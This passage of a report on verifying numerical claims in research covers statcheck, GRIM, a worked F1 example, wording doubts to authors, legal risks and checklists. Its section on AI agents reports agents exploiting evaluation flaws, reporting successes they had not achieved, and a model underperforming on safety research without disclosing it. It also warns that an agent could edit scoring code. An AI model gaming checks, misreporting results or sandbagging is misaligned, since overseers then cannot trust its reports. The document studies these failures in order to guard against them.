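For numerical claims, the second check can be an exact calculation. A language model finds the relevant figures in the paper, and an ordinary program tests them. Anyone can rerun the program and get the same answer, and a human only has to confirm that the model copied the right figures.

Pleunes (2025) tried this with statcheck and GRIM in the Leiden thesis mentioned earlier, *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*. In the statcheck version, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini extracts each test statistic and p-value, and a Python script recalculates the p-value. This version found 98.4% of the eligible results in 40 psychology articles, for about two cents per article. The original statcheck found 61.2% in an earlier test on a larger version of the same set, because it recognises only one strict format.

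The script flagged 64 results as inconsistent, and 60 of them were (53 if a p-value printed as ".000" isn't treated as an error). All four false flags came from the model's reading mistakes. It confused "<" and ">" three times and once mistook a one-tailed test for a two-tailed one. The script missed only one inconsistency, because Python had turned "4.00" into 4.0 and the script therefore allowed for too much rounding. Programs like this should store the printed figures as text.

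The GRIM version did much worse. In 30 articles with suitable averages, it flagged 104 averages as impossible, but only 20 of these (19.2%) were among the 61 that Brown and Heathers had marked by hand. It missed the other 41. Brown warned that the marks were incomplete and probably included a few mistakes, so the real precision may be somewhat higher.

Here too, the mistakes came from reading the articles rather than from the arithmetic. The model often treated averages of continuous measurements as averages of whole numbers, and sometimes paired an average with the wrong sample size. It read each article in pieces of 1,000 words, so the sample size was often in a different piece from the average. More than half of the missed averages were in tables that the software couldn't convert to text. Current models can read a whole paper at once, including tables, which should solve some of these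 problems. But they still have to work out what the participants were asked and how many answered, and a wrong guess can produce a false flag even when the calculation is correct.

*sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program whose exact text checks found 67 of 68 planted faults in citations and cross-references, with no false flags. But the full program produced 1,755 findings on 27 papers. Most of these came from looking up references in databases, often by title alone, and that step caused most of the false flags.

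A model may not use the tools it is given. In Zubeldia and colleagues' audit, Claude Code could run Python with either a short or a long prompt, but it wrote no scripts with the short one. With the long one, it wrote 21 in the astrophysics test and found 91% of the numerical errors, compared with 79% for the same model without tools. Claude Code could also download papers, but it never did so to check a citation. Skepthical always reads the cited papers, and it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. Building an exact test into the procedure is therefore safer than leaving the model to decide whether to run it.

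### Implausible results from AI agents

Results produced by AI systems need as much checking as anyone else's. In 2025, Sakana AI claimed 10- to 100-fold speed-ups that turned out to come from a flaw in the evaluation. The size of the claim was itself suspicious because, by the limit given in the section on ceilings, a 100-fold gain is possible only if the old program used at most 1% of the chip's top speed.

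Such flaws are especially dangerous when an agent tries many solutions and keeps the best. If one of 1,000 programs gets around the check for correct answers and appears 100 times faster, the agent will choose it over the 999 legitimate ones.

Agents also report successes that they haven't achieved. When Salunkhe and colleagues had agents reproduce papers, the grader couldn't confirm 43% of the successes the agents reported. Litvak, who built the psychology benchmark with Claude, says Claude first tried overly simple methods for deciding whether a system had found an error. The results would have been wrong if Litvak hadn't noticed. Disappointing results can be unreliable too. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on safety research than on matched tasks and didn't disclose this.

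### Checks before an assistant reports a result

An assistant that has run an experiment has the code, the data and the predictions, so it can run checks that a reader can't. Most of these checks take little time compared with the experiment.

- Calculate every number in the report with a script that reads the saved predictions, and record which run each number came from. Searching the output for the number afterwards isn't enough, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues found.
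- Run the scoring code on answers whose score is already known. An empty answer should get nothing, random guesses should score at chance level, and the reference answers should get full marks. A speed test should reject a program that does nothing.
- Compare the result with a simple baseline, the best earlier score and the ceiling. If the result is above the ceiling, the assistant should look for the cause before it reports anything.
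- Look for records that appear in both the training and test sets, and check that each person's data are on one side of the split. If the score still looks too high, run the label-shuffling test.
- Count all the runs, including those that crashed or that the assistant abandoned, and say how it chose the one in the report. The baseline should have had the same number of tries.
- State which planned steps it skipped or replaced. Readers and other AI systems are bad at noticing what is missing, so this is the information they are least likely to recover on their own.

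The agent should be able to read the scoring code and test answers only when necessary, and should never be able to edit them. Otherwise it can change the check along with the result, by accident or because the change raises its score. For the same reason, a separate program should run the checks and attach their output to the report, including the output of failed checks.

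## How should a reviewer run the checks and report a doubt?

A reviewer who has only the paper, and perhaps one afternoon, can't run every check. It makes sense to start with those that take minutes and give a definite answer, and to leave until last those that take days or depend on a guess. James Heathers's 2025 textbook follows much the same order. According to Motulsky in *Book Review*, it starts with whether percentages add up to 100, goes on to tests such as GRIM and SPRITE, and has a section on choosing which papers deserve a closer look.

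| Check | What the reviewer does | What to ask the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Recalculates each score from the others and from the number of cases | What are the four counts of the confusion matrix? |
| Described protocol | Repeats the calculation for other plausible setups | How many cases, folds and runs does each score cover, and how did you average them? |
| Ceilings and baselines | Compares the score with simple methods, earlier papers and the quality of the labels | How many settings did you try for each baseline? How did you establish the labels? |
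| Leakage | Looks for steps before the split, repeated people and features that give away the answer | What did you do before splitting the data, and did you split by person? |
| Code and data | Counts test cases, searches for duplicates, reruns the scoring or the training | Can you share the prediction for every test case and the scoring script? |

The order of the checks also matters because later checks depend on earlier ones. Comparing an F1 score with those in other papers is of little use until the reviewer knows which cases it covers.

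### One paper from start to finish

Suppose a paper describes a model trained to detect a disease from blood tests. The dataset has 60 patients with the disease and 240 without, and the paper mentions ten stratified folds and "oversampling to address class imbalance". It reports an accuracy of 0.96, a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.96.

The accuracy is consistent with the sensitivity and specificity, since 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.958. A sensitivity of 0.95 means that the model found 57 of the 60 patients, and a specificity of 0.96 means 9 or 10 false alarms among the other 240. F1 is then 114/126 or 114/127, both of which round to 0.90, not the reported 0.96.

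**Described protocol.** The authors may have averaged F1 over the folds, each of which has 6 patients with the disease and 24 without. That average is highest if every mistake falls in the same fold. With 3 missed patients and 9 false alarms, that fold has an F1 of 6/18, or 0.33, and the other nine have 1. The average is 0.93, so no arrangement of the mistakes reaches 0.96. (Ten repeats of the cross-validation could, but only if the model got nearly everyone wrong in about four of the 100 folds and made almost no mistakes in the rest.)

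Oversampling the 60 patients to 240 would give a balanced set of 480 cases. If the model got 229 of the 240 positives and 230 of the 240 negatives right, sensitivity would be 0.954, specificity 0.958, and accuracy and F1 both 0.956. All four round to the printed scores, so the test data probably included synthetic cases.

Another possible explanation is that the reported F1 is an average over both classes, weighted by class size, which some software also prints. On the real patients the F1 for the healthy class is about 0.975, so the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.905, or 0.96. This explanation is less likely because a weighted-average sensitivity would equal the accuracy, and the sensitivity in the same table doesn't. The authors would have had to mix two conventions, which does happen. A third decimal might settle it, since a sensitivity of 0.954 fits 229 out of 240 but no whole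 number out of 60.

Suppose the best earlier paper on these patients reported an F1 of 0.88. The new model seems eight points better, but on the same patients the gain is about two points, or roughly four fewer mistakes among 300 people. The reviewer could also ask how the authors established the diagnosis. If doctors agree on only 90% of such patients, an accuracy of 0.96 would be surprising, though not impossible.

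The timing of the oversampling now matters more than the F1. If the authors oversampled before making the folds, copies of the test patients leaked into the training data and inflated the sensitivity. If they made the folds first and balanced the test folds separately, nothing leaked, and only the F1 is misleading.

**Code and data.** A file of test predictions would answer part of the question at once, because it would have either 300 rows or 480. With the full code, the reviewer could find the line that does the oversampling, move it inside the training folds and rerun the experiment. That could take hours or days, so it is worth asking the authors first:

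> The paper describes 60 patients with the disease and 240 without, in ten stratified folds. If the scores come from these 300 patients, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.96 mean 57 true positives and 9 or 10 false positives. That gives an F1 of 0.90, or at most 0.93 if you averaged it over the folds of one run, but the table has 0.96. I may have misunderstood the setup. An F1 of 0.96 would fit 240 positive and 240 negative test cases, or an average of both classes' F1 weighted by class size. Which F1 did you report? Did you oversample before or after making the folds, and did any test fold contain added cases? Could you add the confusion matrix, summed over the ten test folds?

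The authors can answer this in a few minutes if they kept their predictions, and the answer determines what happens next.

| Reply | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The F1 is a weighted average over real patients | The authors should relabel it and add the 0.90. The other scores stand. |
| They balanced each test fold after the split | Sensitivity and specificity roughly stand, and F1 falls to about 0.90. |
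| They oversampled before the split | None of the scores is reliable, and they need to rerun the experiment. |
| They don't say | The doubt remains, and the reviewer can tell the editor exactly what is missing. |

### Wording a flag

The question to the authors contains the reported numbers, the assumption about the experiment, the calculation, and the innocent explanations that the reviewer could think of. Here is a bad version of the same flag:

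> The reported F1 is mathematically impossible. The authors have clearly leaked their test data. This fatal flaw casts doubt on the integrity of the entire paper.

If the authors used a weighted average, they can refute the bad version in one sentence, and the editor may then ignore the rest of the review. Even if they did test on synthetic cases, the scores alone don't show that anything leaked into training. The bad version also gives the authors no calculation to check and no question to answer.

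PubPeer's *Frequently asked questions* sets similar rules for comments. It forbids allegations of misconduct and tells commenters to rely on facts that anyone can verify. Someone who thinks a result is numerically impossible should normally include the calculation. The page also lists adjectives that are often unjustified, including "glaring" and "fatal", and suggests that commenters imagine defending their comments in court.

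When someone reruns a study, "failed to reproduce" can mean many things. BITSS's *Guidance for Constructive Communication Between Reproducers and Original Authors* recommends saying which results reproduced and which didn't, explaining how large a difference counts as a failure, and writing about the study instead of its author. For the invented paper, a reviewer might write, "The code gives the printed accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, but an F1 of 0.90 for the disease class."

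Critics who plan to publish can also show the authors their criticism first. Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, sends authors a draft seven days before posting and links to any response, according to its *Policy on Soliciting Feedback From Authors* (2019). Seeing the draft lets the authors point out a misunderstanding before it becomes public.

### The statcheck reports on PubPeer

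In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a PhD student at Tilburg University, ran statcheck on more than 50,000 psychology papers and posted a report on each one to PubPeer, whether or not the program had found an error. Authors got an email once the report was up.

Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, complained in Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies* about getting an email that led to a report of zero errors. The checking program flagged two results in another of her papers. She agreed that the paper needed a correction, because a number was missing, but thought the p-values were right. She said she would accept a check that was right 99% of the time, but not 90%.

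Even 99% may not be enough for this purpose. The program extracted just under 700,000 results, or between 13 and 14 per paper. If it wrongly flagged 1% of correct results at random, about one flawless paper in eight would get at least one false flag. At 4%, the worst rate in Nuijten and colleagues' published comparison, about two in five would.

In *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016), the German Psychological Society objected that authors had no chance to check or comment on statcheck's results before they became public. It added that a false flag was hard to remove from PubPeer and that, by the time it was removed, the researcher's reputation had already suffered. It wanted researchers to stop using statcheck, even in scientific articles, until its error rates were clear.

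Hartgerink (2016), in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society*, replied that authors could comment on the reports and could best verify them. He admitted that the version he had used misread one kind of test in 151 of 50,845 papers, and said he was rescanning the papers with a newer version and would post corrections. He also mentioned a group that had found two of its own reporting mistakes through a report, which one member called a "great service".

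The program's developers, including Hartgerink, had answered two days earlier in another *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016). They said that they had already compared statcheck with manual checks, and that writing privately to authors about errors had not led to any documented corrections.

That is a good argument for publishing flags, but only after someone has checked them. The society was right about that, but its call for a general halt went too far because the developers had published error rates. A Retraction Watch reader suggested a better procedure of posting reports on the faulty papers in a batch of 1,000, fixing any bugs this revealed, and then moving to a larger batch. PubPeer now says it may limit campaigns that post general comments on many papers.

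### What journals did with the same program

Statcheck caused much less trouble when journals used it before publication. Since the start of 2017, the publisher PsychOpen (2017) has run it on every accepted research article and asked authors to correct any inconsistencies. An author can then answer a false alarm with a short email instead of a public defence.

There is some evidence that using statcheck during peer review reduces inconsistencies in reported p-values. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared two journals that did this with two similar journals that didn't, using more than 7,000 articles from before and after the change. Inconsistent p-values became less common considerably faster in the journals that used statcheck, as did those that affected whether a result was significant. Nuijten and Wicherts call this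 preliminary support. The journals weren't assigned at random, and a journal that adopts statcheck may tighten other rules at the same time.

Correcting a published paper is harder, especially in machine learning, where most important papers appear at conferences. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the conferences have no robust process for correcting errors in published papers. They propose a separate track for papers that challenge earlier research, which would give critics a publication for their work.

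### Legal risks

Critics who go public can be sued. In 2021 the three researchers who run the blog Data Colada told Harvard that they had found evidence of fabricated data in four studies co-written by Francesca Gino, a professor at its business school. Harvard investigated, asked the journals for retractions and placed her on unpaid leave. The researchers then published their evidence. Gino, who denies the allegations, sued them and Harvard for $25 million in 2023.

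Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2024) explain in *Our (First?) Day In Court* that they defended themselves by arguing that the data and analysis they had published were facts, and that their conclusion that someone had altered the data was an opinion based on those facts. The ACLU's *Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023) describes the American rule in similar terms. The law protects an opinion, even an unjustified one, if the speaker discloses the facts behind it and those facts are not themselves defamatory. This is another reason for a reviewer to include the calculation when reporting a doubt.

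The judge dismissed Francesca Gino's defamation claims in September 2024 (Byrne, 2024, *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino's Defamation Claims Against Harvard & Data Colada*). He treated her as a public figure, so she had to show that her critics knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. An author who is not a public figure would not have to prove as much.

The critics won, but the judge decided that Gino did not have to pay their legal expenses, according to *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (Byrne, 2025). The rest of the case lasted until November 2026, when he ruled for Harvard on all eight claims before him. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that he stressed he was not deciding whether Gino had committed misconduct. Gino has since asked him to reconsider her contract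 claim, according to *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026).

Other American courts have sided with critics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Drug Company's Libel Lawsuit Against Scientists Dismissed* covers a suit by Cassava Sciences, which was developing an Alzheimer's drug. The defendants, most of them scientists, had analysed the company's published results in letters to the US drug regulator. They were also short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, but the judge treated their criticism as protected opinion.

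Publishers face the same risk. An air purifier company sued Elsevier for $1 billion after the publisher declined to retract a study of the company's technology. A judge ended the four-year suit in October 2026 because the company's evidence was too weak, according to Retraction Watch's *Federal U.S. judge tosses $1 billion defamation lawsuit against Elsevier* (2026).

These rulings are all American, and critics in other countries may have less protection. In any country, a confidential question to authors during peer review is probably much safer than a public post.

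### Do checklists prevent errors?

Ideally, authors would find such problems before submitting. In the model info sheets mentioned earlier, they have to argue that their paper is free of each main kind of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan, who proposed the sheets, note that most papers that use machine learning to make scientific claims don't present any of these arguments in full. Filling in a sheet for the invented paper would have meant explaining why the added cases never reached the test folds, and the authors might have noticed the mistake while writing the answer.

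Filling in or judging a sheet takes some expertise, though. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that subtle leakage could go unnoticed in fields where neither authors nor reviewers know much about machine learning, and that a wrong answer could falsely reassure a reviewer. They argue that a precise wrong answer is at least easier to challenge than no answer.

*REFORMS*, a checklist by 19 researchers including Kapoor and Narayanan, is broader, with 32 items that also cover study design, data quality, uncertainty and whether the results apply elsewhere. Referees with doubts about a paper can ask for a completed checklist with the revised version. In AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, the checklist's developers cite a paper whose reported 97% accuracy in predicting hit songs turned out to be due to leakage. They also say that a checklist is far from enough. Nobody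 seems to have tested whether papers that use REFORMS or the info sheets contain fewer errors.

There is more evidence on conference checklists, but it mostly concerns what authors report. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses to a checklist that language-processing conferences introduced in 2020. Authors then reported more about settings, validation scores and summary statistics. The 46% of submissions whose authors said they would release their code got 8% higher reproducibility ratings from reviewers, but these ratings were impressions, as the reviewers had not rerun anything.

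*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that when NeurIPS tried a checklist in 2019, submissions with a "yes" answer had a higher acceptance rate for many of the questions. Only 34% of the reviewers asked said the answers were useful for evaluating a submission.

NeurIPS now rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them. Its instructions, reprinted in *Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (2026), allow authors to answer "no" if they give a proper reason, and a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. This removes some of the pressure to give a false "yes", but authors who know that "yes" is associated with acceptance may still feel it.

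A yes/no question would probably not have caught the problem in the invented paper. Its authors described their folds and mentioned oversampling, so they could honestly have answered "yes" when asked whether they had explained their evaluation. Asking for the number of positive and negative test cases behind each score would have worked better, because the answer would have been either 60 positive and 240 negative or 240 of each.
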